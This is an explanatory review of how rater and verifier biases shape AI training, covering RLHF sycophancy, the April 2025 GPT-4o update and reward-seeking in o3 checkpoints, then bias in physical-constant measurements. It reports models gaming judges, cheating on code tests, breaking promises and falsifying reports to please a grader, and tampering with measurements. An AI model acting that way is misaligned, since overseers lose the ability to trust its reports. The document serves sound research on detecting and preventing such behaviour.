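Faults that nobody planted can also cause a collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe a model whose LLM judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs against an AI judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Like "python", these triggers work on every question. They also show why it is more worrying than J indicates that the language model checking mathematics answers detected only 9–13% of errors. If any of the errors it misses share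 a feature that is easy to reproduce, the model being trained may learn to produce it.

Wrong answer keys reward a particular wrong answer to a particular question, so no single habit is rewarded on every question, but the errors can still have a common source. One study in the review replaced correct keys with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Like the labels on the fake bank emails, these reinforcement-learning keys agree with mistakes that the learner could easily make anyway.

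Gupta and Joshi conclude that a verifier's errors do the most harm when the model can find and reproduce whatever triggers them. That fits the experiments so far, but 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and other models may behave differently. For example, the Llama model that collapsed under random errors resisted a way of cheating on code tests that Qwen models of similar size learned.

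## When does optimization make a rater's bias larger?

A model inherits a rater's bias when it learns to favor a feature about as strongly as the rater does, and amplifies the bias when it favors the feature more strongly. The verifier that accepted any answer containing "python" had an extreme bias. Human raters and reward models usually have milder ones, such as choosing the more flattering of two equally good answers slightly more than half the time. Training can still make a model favor flattery strongly, because reinforcement learning pushes it toward the highest-scoring answers rather than toward the proportions in which raters chose them.

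In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when optimization makes a rater's bias larger. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user states or implies.

### From a 55% preference to a 76% habit

When developers add a penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, training aims to maximize

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

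The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the new model's probabilities for its answers depart from the old ones. A large β makes the penalty small, so β measures how hard the training optimizes. For each prompt, the best possible model follows a known formula:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In this idealized training, optimization only changes the probabilities of answers that the starting model could already have given.

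The level of any trait in the new model is therefore a weighted average over the old answers. Subtracting the old, unweighted average gives the main result of the paper:

change in the trait = Cov(trait, e^(β × reward)) / Z

The trait grows exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that among the starting model's answers, those with more of the trait tend to have larger weights. This holds whether raters like the trait itself or something that usually comes with it.

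Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 55% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is a lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. If the reward model learns the lead exactly, optimization multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(0.2 × β), which is 7.4 when β is 10. If 30% of the starting model's answers are flattering, the odds rise from 30:70 to about 223:70, so 76% of the new model's answers are flattering.

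| β | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

The reward model is exactly as biased as the raters in every row. Each extra unit of β applies the raters' slight preference once more, multiplying the odds of flattery by 55/45. If raters made only random errors, flattery would not covary with the reward, and its share would stay at 30%.

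Developers can also use a reward model without any further training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for this method:

change in the trait = N × Cov(trait, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. Only the ranking matters here, so a tiny lead can have a large effect. If flattering answers always scored slightly higher than plain ones, a flattering answer would win whenever at least one of the N answers flattered. With N at 4, that happens 76% of the time, even if the lead is only 0.01 points. Real answers also differ in accuracy, clarity and much else, which dilutes the effect of such a small lead.

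### When sycophancy shrinks instead

Raters who like flattery may still prefer accuracy. If they give a correction 0.3 points for accuracy and a flattering answer 0.2 for flattery, the flattering answer trails by 0.1. At a β of 10, optimization reduces the share of flattering answers from 30% to 14%. The bias still does harm, because without it the share would fall to 2%. A developer who sees sycophancy decline during training therefore can't conclude that the raters are unbiased.

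The starting model matters too. If it almost never endorses a particular false belief, optimization has little to reweight. With the same lead of 0.2 points and a β of 10, a flattering answer that appeared once in 1,000 attempts would appear about seven times in 1,000 after optimization.

Whether sycophancy grows or shrinks can also depend on how hard the training optimizes. When β is small, sycophancy grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. As β increases, the highest-scoring answers of each kind count for more. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10%, perhaps the most tactful, score 3. Agreement has the higher average, and at a β of 0.5 its share rises from 30% to 34%. At a β of 2 its share falls to 7%, because training now strongly favors the few high-scoring corrections. The reverse can happen if a few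 agreeing answers score extremely well.

Shapira and colleagues show that the effect of weak optimization depends on the average log-odds in comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction, not just on how often raters prefer agreement. In this average, heavy defeats count for more than narrow wins. If 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 2% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons. But its average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections, so very weak optimization would reduce agreement.

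### Do real reward models favor agreement?

Shapira and colleagues studied this question using SycophancyEval, a public dataset of prompts in which factual questions come with a user's doubtful view. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. In other prompts, the user challenges an answer the model has already given.

For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored them. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers supporting the user scored higher on average. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

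The researchers then split the prompts by the direction of this tilt and applied best-of-N selection to a Llama model that had not gone through RLHF. As N increased, the selected answers agreed with the user more often where the reward favored agreement, and less often where it favored correction. This result is partly built into the test, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. But it measured the tilt on a different language model's answers, so the experiment does show that the tilt carries over between language models. A version of the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting point. That comparison covered all the prompts together, so it can't show whether the change followed the tilt.

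The figure of 30–40% is uncertain because the two sets of answers differed in more than whether they agreed with the user. The instructions for agreeing answers forbade any hint that the user could be wrong, so those answers probably sounded more confident, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. Some prompts also contained no false belief, such as one that asked for the model's favorite color and suggested blue.

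Where the reward does favor agreement, the bias probably comes from the raters, who may want an answer to be kind to the user or may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes have a stronger effect when people rate answers to their own prompts. A rater who believes that muscle turns into fat is likely to mark down a correction no matter who asked the question, but a rater who wrote the prompt always shares the belief expressed in it. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this conjecture. A developer could test it by having both each prompt's writer and a stranger rate the same answers.

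### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT are rating answers to their own prompts. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, after adding these clicks to the model's training rewards. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

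OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. That night engineers changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account describes a change in the balance between several rewards. The update combined new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified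 the shift.

The covariance result makes this explanation plausible. When developers add up several rewards, the leads those rewards give flattery also add up, in proportion to the weights. As an invented example, suppose the main reward takes 0.2 points off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 0.5. Each rater's bias and the strength of optimization stay fixed, with β again at 10 and 30% of answers flattering at the start. Training on the main reward alone would leave 5% flattering answers. Giving the thumbs signal 20% of the weight would leave 19%, and giving it 40% would raise the share to 49%.

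OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Such tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they shared a source of bias with the new training signal. A weather model has the same problem when it is scored against the record it learned from. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

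The episode is weaker evidence about causes than about testing, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements of how much each change contributed. The episode fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, but users' clicks also differ from paid raters' judgments in many other ways.

### How closely does training follow the theory?

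The theory assumes that the reward model learned from unlimited comparisons and that training reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models learn from limited data and may be unable to represent the raters' preferences. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which the comparisons favor agreement on average, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards favor correction. Real training stops before reaching that optimum and cannot adjust each answer's probability separately.

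Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the theory holds in practice in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They made eight edited versions of a reward model, which gave more or less credit for headings and bold type, lists, closing summaries and lists of outside resources. They sampled answers from six partly trained copies of a small Qwen model and calculated how each feature covaried with the change in reward. After finalizing their forecasts, they trained all six copies with each edited reward model and with an unedited control, in 54 runs.

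Two of the edits made answers so long that many reached the length limit, so the researchers excluded those two edits from the main analysis under a rule set in advance. For the other six edits, the covariance predicted a consistent direction for 20 of the 24 changes in the four features, and all 20 predictions were right after 200 training steps. The covariance also explained 82% of the change in headings and bold type, lists and length.

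Wang and colleagues compared this with a more obvious method. They deleted a feature from an answer, recorded how far the score fell, and used these drops to predict how the model's behavior would change. This explained only 50%, mainly because it missed changes in length. Formatted answers tend to be longer, so a reward model that gives more credit for formatting may also give higher scores to long answers. A developer who checks only the features that an edit targets could miss the feature that grows most.

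The theory predicted the eventual size of the changes much less accurately. The main runs used a penalty that corresponds to a β of 200, and under the exact formula a lead of 0.1 points would multiply an answer's odds by almost 500 million. When the researchers varied the penalty, the initial response did not depend on β, and the response later leveled off at about half the level the theory implies. Early in training, the learning rate and number of steps determined how far the model moved. The 76% in the flattery example is therefore what complete optimization would produce, and a real training run with the same penalty might stop well below it.

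Forecasts of quality were also reliable for only a short part of training. Wang and colleagues measured how much the original reward model overrated the answers relative to two stronger reward models. Over the first 30 steps, the covariance ranked the edits by their effect on this gap almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.94). By step 200, the ranking of the artificial edits had reversed, although the ranking of three real upgrades to the reward model had not. The covariance describes the model's answers at the start of training, and it can grow or change sign as those answers change.

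A trait can also spread when the reward contains no errors. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions with four options. The prompt included a hint from a user, but the model earned a reward only for the right answer. When the hints were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the test.

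The reward was accurate, but the model could easily earn it by following the hint. A hint that is right half the time is correct twice as often as a random guess among four options. The training questions therefore made the model more likely to follow users, even though no rater had favored agreement. A developer whose model has become more sycophantic should examine the prompts as well as the raters.

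Soubki and colleagues describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. The equation has the same form as the result for sycophancy, but the weight is the factor by which a training step actually changed each answer's probability. For a trait that depends only on the prompt and the answer, the equation is exact under any training method. But a developer can calculate it only after the step, whereas Wang and colleagues' method gives a forecast.

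### Models that learn to follow the grader

Besides specific habits such as flattery, formatting and following hints, training may also reward the more general habit of forming a belief about what the grader rewards and acting on it. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organization, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend give the same answers whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

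*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow the grader's preferences or their developer's by changing what the models believed those preferences were. The researchers used four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals, because a model may disbelieve preferences stated in the prompt or recognize a test. One copy learned, for example, that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, and another learned the reverse. The difference between the two copies' code showed whose preference mattered more.

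The experiment covered three coding style issues and 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the differences changed fairly little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions had merely become better at absorbing the documents, since that should have affected every pair of parties.

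The researchers also tested the model's honesty. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
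|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, and far less honest otherwise. The gap in honesty between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. In an example from the researchers' blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and a late version answered 4 when the user asked for a random odd number.

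Following the grader's preferences can raise a model's reward on almost any task, while a specific habit such as using bold type raises it only where the grader likes that habit. By the covariance argument, training on many different tasks should therefore favor following the grader. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which more varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is rare at the start. A rater's bias could affect a reward-seeking model's answers sooner. Ordinary training amplifies flattery only after the model has produced flattering answers and earned higher rewards for them, but a reward-seeking model might flatter as soon as it learns that the rater likes flattery.

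Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose aims they knew. They trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The method also gave much higher readings for a model after Redwood Research, another safety organization, trained it in a setting where it learned to cheat on coding tests. In one test of coding style, beliefs about the grader shifted that model's choices by 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after. For a second model trained in the same way, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

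The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. On some of these, the increase was small or uncertain. The fine-tuning could also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not detect. The versions they tested had received no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 model that OpenAI released.

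## What can the readings alone never reveal about their own error?

Researchers could measure most of the biases described so far because they had something besides the readings, such as an answer key, a blood-gas value or a feature that they had added to an answer themselves. A developer who has only the readings cannot do the same, however many there are. Two explanations always fit them equally well:

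reading = t + b + noise (the true value is t and the bias is b)

reading = (t + b) + 0 + noise (the true value is t + b and there is no bias)

If t is the true weight of a bag of flour and b is the scale's bias, then t + b is 1,030 g both for a 1,000 g bag on a scale that reads 30 g high and for a 1,030 g bag on a correct scale. Both cases give any set of readings exactly the same probability, so no set of readings can distinguish them. More readings determine the sum t + b more precisely, but not how much of it is true weight and how much is bias. Statisticians call the sum identifiable, because enough data of this kind would determine it, and they call t and b non-identifiable.

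The scatter in the readings shows the noise. The readings can also show a change in the bias, if someone weighs the same bag of flour every week and the average drifts. But that person has to know, from something other than the scale, that the flour has stayed the same.

### Agreement between raters

Adding raters does not help reveal a bias that they all share. Suppose the quality of a set of essays has a standard deviation of one point, and each grader makes independent random errors of the same size. Any two graders' scores then have a correlation of 0.5. Now suppose all the graders also give extra points for length, which is unrelated to quality in these essays, and these extra points also have a standard deviation of one point. The correlation between graders rises to 0.67, because their scores now share two sources of variation instead of one. But the correlation between a grader's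 scores and true quality falls from 0.71 to 0.58. Someone who saw only the scores would think the grading had improved.

High agreement means that raters respond consistently to the same features, which may be the wrong ones. Low agreement is more informative on questions of fact, since two raters who often contradict each other cannot both be reliable. Kohli had to compare nine AI judges with human labels to discover that they were sometimes wrong even when unanimous.

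### Better answers, or a taste for length?

Comparisons between answers have the same problem when the judge likes long ones. In the model that Xu and colleagues fitted to AI judges, each answer has a quality θ, and the judge adds a bonus c to answers with elaboration, called "long" here for short. Leaving aside the order of the answers, the lead of A over B is

lead = (θ_A − θ_B) + c × (x_A − x_B)

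where x is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Suppose that A is long, B is short, and the judge chooses A 62% of the time. At least two explanations fit.

| | Judge likes length | Judge is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of A (long) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Quality of B (short) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bonus for length | 1.0 | 0 |
| Lead of A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the judge chooses A | 62% | 62% |

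B is the better answer in the first column and A in the second. Xu and colleagues prove that the same exchange works for every comparison at once. Add any number δ to the quality of every long answer, and subtract δ from the bonus:

(θ_A + δx_A) − (θ_B + δx_B) + (c − δ)(x_A − x_B) = (θ_A − θ_B) + c(x_A − x_B)

When a long answer is compared with a short one, the difference in quality rises by δ and the bonus falls by δ. When two long answers are compared, both gain δ, which cancels, and nothing changes for two short answers. Every probability stays the same, so no further comparison between these answers would separate quality from the bonus.

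The researchers checked this on real verdicts from four open models, in 48 pools that each combined one judge with one set of answers. For each of a range of bonus values, they refitted the qualities and calculated the likelihood, which is the probability that the fitted model gives to the judge's actual choices. In all 48 pools, the logarithm of the likelihood was the same to four decimal places at every bonus value. This was true from the smallest pools, with 240 comparisons, to the largest, with 6,320.

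This result already followed from the algebra, but the check also exposed a mistake that is easy to make. In an earlier version, Xu and colleagues changed the bonus without refitting the qualities. The likelihood then fell sharply, as if the data contained evidence about the bias. They acknowledge that psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities and attitudes, have long known about closely related problems. They object that people who "debias" AI judges report the result as if the data had determined it.

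A reward model trained on these choices has the same ambiguity, because they do not show how much of its score reflects quality.

### What a "debiased" score rests on

Software that fits this model still returns a single value for the bonus, because the fit includes a prior, a set of assumptions about which values are plausible. The comparisons determine only each answer's apparent quality, θ + cx. The prior treats true quality as unrelated to length, so it attributes to bias whatever part of apparent quality goes along with length:

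estimated bonus ≈ covariance of apparent quality and length / variance of length

The prior also pulls the estimate slightly toward zero. When every answer is either long or short, the ratio is the average apparent quality of the long answers minus that of the short ones. If the long answers average 2.0 and the short ones 1.2, the method takes about 0.8 points off every long answer. If the long answers really were 0.8 points better, the method removes a real difference in quality.

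Whether the correction helps therefore depends on whether the assumption is true. Xu and colleagues designed their main experiment so that it was. With a small Llama model as the judge, the correction increased the share of the five best answers that the ranking found from 50% to 82%. But in SummEval, a public collection of machine-written summaries that people have scored, longer summaries tended to be better, and the same correction lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

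In simulations, the correction began to do harm when the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mostly on the number of answers and the strength of the true bias. A developer who has only comparisons knows neither the correlation nor the strength of the bias, so they can't use these results to tell whether the correction would do harm. To find out, they need outside information, such as a few trusted labels or the same content written at two lengths.

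### Who counts as neutral?

Raters with different biases might seem to solve the problem, because their biases could cancel. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, examine this hope in the case of Community Notes, the system in which volunteers rate fact-checking notes on the social network X. Its algorithm tries to separate a note's quality from the reviewers' politics. In simplified form, the model is

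rating = quality of the note + reviewer's leaning × note's leaning

where negative numbers mean left and positive numbers mean right. In their example, note A leans left (−1) and note B leans right (+1), and three reviewers rate both.

| Reviewer | Leaning, first account | Leaning, second account | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
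| 3 | 2 | 1 | −1.2 | 2.6 |

In the first account, reviewer 2 is neutral, and note A has a quality of 0.8 and note B 0.6. In the second, the neutral point lies halfway between reviewers 2 and 3, and A has a quality of −0.2 and B 1.6. Both accounts reproduce all six ratings exactly, but A is better in the first and B in the second. Gamba and colleagues prove that any two notes with different leanings can swap ranks in this way, so no method that uses only the ratings can always rank them correctly.

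The standard algorithm still has to set a neutral point. Because it penalizes large values, it sets that point between true neutrality and the average reviewer. If quality is unrelated to leaning, the ranking is correct when the average reviewer is neutral and otherwise tilts toward the majority's side. No one can tell from the ratings alone which is true. Gamba and colleagues tested the core formula on simulated ratings, while the real system adds filters and display rules. But a filter that changes which reviewers count also moves the average, so someone still has to decide who is neutral.

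### Ties that the form does not record

Some information is missing because the form never collected it. Suppose that raters choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time, and the form has no option for a tie. Perhaps 60% of them prefer A and 40% prefer B. Or perhaps 20% prefer A, nobody prefers B, and the other 80% see no difference and choose at random. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that forced choices cannot determine the share of ties. The recorded share is

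share choosing A = share preferring A + a × share seeing a tie

where a is the chance that an undecided rater picks A. Even if a developer knew a, this one equation would leave two unknowns.

The researchers also simulated 1,000 comparisons, a fifth of them ties. When the raters could report ties, the average error in the estimated probability of a tie disappeared. When they had to pick a side at random for each tie, the estimate was still about 10 percentage points too low at the end.

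A Bradley–Terry reward model would give A a lead of 0.4 points in both versions of the 60% example, so training would treat the sharp division of opinion in the first the same as the widespread indifference in the second. A tie button would reveal the indifference, but it would not show whether the tied answers were both good or both bad. That was the more serious gap in the harmlessness data that Yeh and colleagues reviewed.

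### Rewards that could be upside down

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) worked out how much this ambiguity hurts an agent that learns from rewards. They imagine a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum. The robot sees only the readings, say 1 for each minute in the shower and 0.6 for each minute baking cakes.

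The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image in which each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r. The sensor distorts the rewards so that its readings are the same in both worlds.

| Activity | Reading | True reward if the sensor is right | True reward in the mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cakes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

However the robot spends 100 minutes, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100, so a plan that earns more in one world earns less in the other. If it always showers, it loses 40 points compared with baking in the mirror-image world, and if it always bakes, it loses 40 compared with showering in the first world. Dividing its time equally limits the loss to 20 in either world, which is the best it can guarantee. More generally, the theorem shows that if the sensor might distort rewards in any way, no agent can bring its worst-case loss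 below half that of the worst possible agent.

Everitt and colleagues call this result unsurprising, and it rests on the extreme assumption that the sensor might do anything. Their second theorem assumes a much easier task, in which only a few situations give false rewards, many situations are good, and the agent can move freely among them. They still construct cases in which the agent does almost as badly as possible, even if it treats the readings only as evidence about the true rewards. Because it cannot learn which readings are false, it may settle permanently on a situation that only looks good.

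An agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each situation's reward from enough other situations and knows a limit on how many of those situations give false readings. That limit has to come from outside the readings, because an agent with only the readings can't distinguish a world where none are false from one where all are false in a consistent way.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the rater

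A similar ambiguity can arise inside a trained model. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 programs as correct or faulty, and a model learns to give the same labels. The model could be working out whether each program is correct, or it could be predicting the engineer's label. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu named these strategies "direct translator" and "human simulator" in their work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned when its developers cannot check the answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the same names.

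If the engineer overlooks the same subtle kind of bug in 20 of the 1,000 programs, a model that reports the truth matches 980 labels and a model that predicts the engineer's labels matches all 1,000, so training favors the second model. If the developers leave out those 20 programs, both models match all the remaining labels, and training favors neither. The two models would differ only on new programs with this kind of bug, which the engineer cannot judge.

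*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of both cases. In the first, the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict. Every model that performs optimally under all conditions then predicts the evaluator instead of reporting its own beliefs. Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect, just as random label flips need not mislead a spam filter. In the second case, the evaluator is always right during training but would make mistakes elsewhere. A training method that does not distinguish between equally capable models may then produce either a model that reports its beliefs or one that predicts the evaluator.

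The second theorem shows that a risk exists, but not how likely it is. Real training methods may not be neutral, since they could favor whichever strategy is easier to learn, and it isn't obvious which one that is. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

Their impossibility result covers training that depends only on what a model does, so developers might still learn something by examining its internal activations. Whether they can depends on what the activations contain when the model gives a false answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) considers a model that can answer as a truthful or an untruthful persona. If the truthful persona's knowledge is present in every context, a developer could extract it even while the model answers untruthfully. But if that knowledge is present only when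 the truthful persona is answering, reading the activations would not reveal it when developers most need it.

### Several measurements of one event

Comparing several instruments that measure the same event in different ways can sometimes expose false readings. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets to test this in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They use "measurement tampering" to mean that an AI system alters the measurements so that a task appears complete when it is not. In one dataset, short programs simulate a vault, and three measurements check whether a diamond is still inside by its shine, hardness and name.

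If the diamond is there, all three readings are positive for the same reason, but if it is gone, each positive reading usually needs a separate cause, and sometimes only one or two are positive. Such contradictory readings made up 15% of the training examples that might involve tampering. Another 10% were the difficult cases, in which all three readings were positive although the diamond was gone.

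One way to look for tampering is to train a detector on the activations of a language model that has learned to predict the readings. The detector learns to separate examples with contradictory readings from simple examples that the developers know are free of tampering. It then scores the examples in which all the readings are positive. On three of the four datasets, this method beat simple baselines but did not match a detector trained on the correct answers. On the fourth, which tested whether programs were correct and was the closest to a problem developers already face, the simple baselines did better.

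These partial successes do not contradict the argument about truth and bias, because the method uses more than the readings. It needs simple examples that the developers can trust, and it works best if false readings have separate causes that sometimes fail. A single fault that affected all three measurements equally would leave them in agreement.

More recently, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tells a model during training how good the oversight is, over a range of levels, and later asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. Earlier studies found that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, which gives some reason to expect this to work. But if none of the training labels came from an ideal evaluator, they fit both a model that would tell such an evaluator the truth and one that would say what a slightly better rater wants to hear.

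## What does comparing independent instruments show?

A second instrument can reveal the first one's error if the two don't share that error. If one scale reads 30 g high and another reads 10 g low, their readings for the same bag of flour will differ by 40 g, but the difference doesn't show how far off each scale is. If both read 30 g high, they will agree. The history of physical constants has well-documented examples of both outcomes. These examples are easier to judge than ratings because physicists have good reason to expect a single right answer.

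The statistician W. J. Youden recalled in *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961) that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the error that either had estimated. Laboratories often based those estimates on the scatter of repeated observations under carefully controlled conditions, which does not reveal a constant bias.

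### Sixteen measurements of gravity

The gravitational constant G, about 6.674 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², sets how strongly two masses attract each other. Every result has the same power of ten and units, so we can compare results by their leading numbers alone. G is the least precisely known of the common physical constants because gravity between objects small enough to fit in a laboratory is extremely weak.

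Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019), in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant*, compared 16 results. The standard deviation of the values was 0.00109, which is 4.2 times the laboratories' median stated uncertainty (0.00026). The table shows seven of the results. The last column gives each result's distance from the weighted mean as a multiple of its stated uncertainty.

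| Experiment | G | Stated uncertainty | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| JILA, Colorado, 2010 | 6.67260 | 0.00025 | −6.8 |
| Huazhong, China, 2009 | 6.67349 | 0.00018 | −4.4 |
| Huazhong, 2018, first method | 6.674184 | 0.000078 | −1.3 |
| Zürich, 2006 | 6.67425 | 0.00012 | −0.3 |
| University of Washington, 2000 | 6.674255 | 0.000092 | −0.4 |
| Huazhong, 2018, second method | 6.674484 | 0.000078 | +2.5 |
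| BIPM, France, 2014 | 6.67554 | 0.00016 | +7.8 |

The standard test of whether such results are consistent, Cochran's Q, squares these distances and adds them up:

Q = sum of [(result − weighted mean) / stated uncertainty]²

If the stated uncertainties are right, Q should be about 15. This number, called the degrees of freedom, is one less than the number of results because the mean is calculated from the same data. For G, Q is 198, a value that would practically never occur by chance. The French result alone contributes 61, but Q is still far too large without it. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, allowed for errors that some of the experiments share and got a Q of 196. Leaving out the French result reduced it only to 132, with 14 degrees of freedom.

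Merkatas and colleagues call the missing part of the stated uncertainties "dark uncertainty", because only a comparison of independent results reveals it. A laboratory can allow only for the errors it knows about. In 1999, for example, the Huazhong group reported 6.6699 ± 0.0007. It later corrected for the air that its large masses displaced and for their uneven density, which raised the value by more than three times the original uncertainty, to 6.6723. The French group found that it had applied a density correction twice.

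As with readings from a single scale, researchers cannot separate G from a laboratory's bias using that laboratory's result alone. With results from 16 laboratories, they can estimate how much the biases vary, because any spread beyond the noise expected from the stated uncertainties must come from differences in bias. One common method gives a typical bias of 0.00056, and another, which allows for more extreme values, gives 0.00127. Both methods assume that the biases are centered on zero. If every laboratory's result were 0.001 too high, Q and the estimated spread of the biases would be the same.

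CODATA, the committee that has to recommend one value, multiplied all the uncertainties by 3.9, which widens the margin of error but doesn't change the weighted mean. The alternative is to add the same dark uncertainty to every result, which makes their weights more equal. With the 16 results above, multiplication gives 6.67429 and one version of the additive method gives 6.67399. Merkatas and colleagues object that both methods make the same adjustment to results near the consensus as to those far from it. Their own method assigns more dark uncertainty to outlying results and gives 6.67408 ± 0.00024. This is reasonable if the central results agree because they are right, but laboratories can also agree on a wrong value.

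### Four methods, one wrong speed of light

Between 1935 and 1941, several groups measured the speed of light and got almost the same answer. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, lists four of the results, in kilometers per second:

| Published | Method | Speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Rotating mirror | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1937 | Electrically modulated light | 299,771 ± 15 |
| 1940 | Electrically modulated light | 299,771 ± 10 |
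| 1941 | Electrically modulated light | 299,776 ± 14 |

The 1935 experiment alone collected almost 3,000 readings of the speed of light over two years. In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended a value of 299,776 ± 4 km/s. The value accepted today is 299,792 km/s, which is about 16 km/s higher, or four times Birge's stated uncertainty.

The consistency test would not have flagged a problem, since Q for these four results is only 0.13 on 3 degrees of freedom. That is suspiciously low, because if the errors had been independent and as large as stated, the results would have agreed this closely only about 1% of the time. In 1957, Birge looked back at a larger set of eight results from six investigators and four methods, and noticed that they also agreed too well, twice as well as their stated errors implied.

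Birge's explanation was that investigators stop looking for errors too soon. A new precision experiment usually begins with faults that put its result far from the accepted value. The investigator corrects these faults one by one until the result is close to that value. "Then he stops!" Birge wrote. Each correction may be sound, but the investigator never finds the remaining errors, whose correction would have moved the result away again. Different methods then give the same wrong value even though their equipment has nothing in common.

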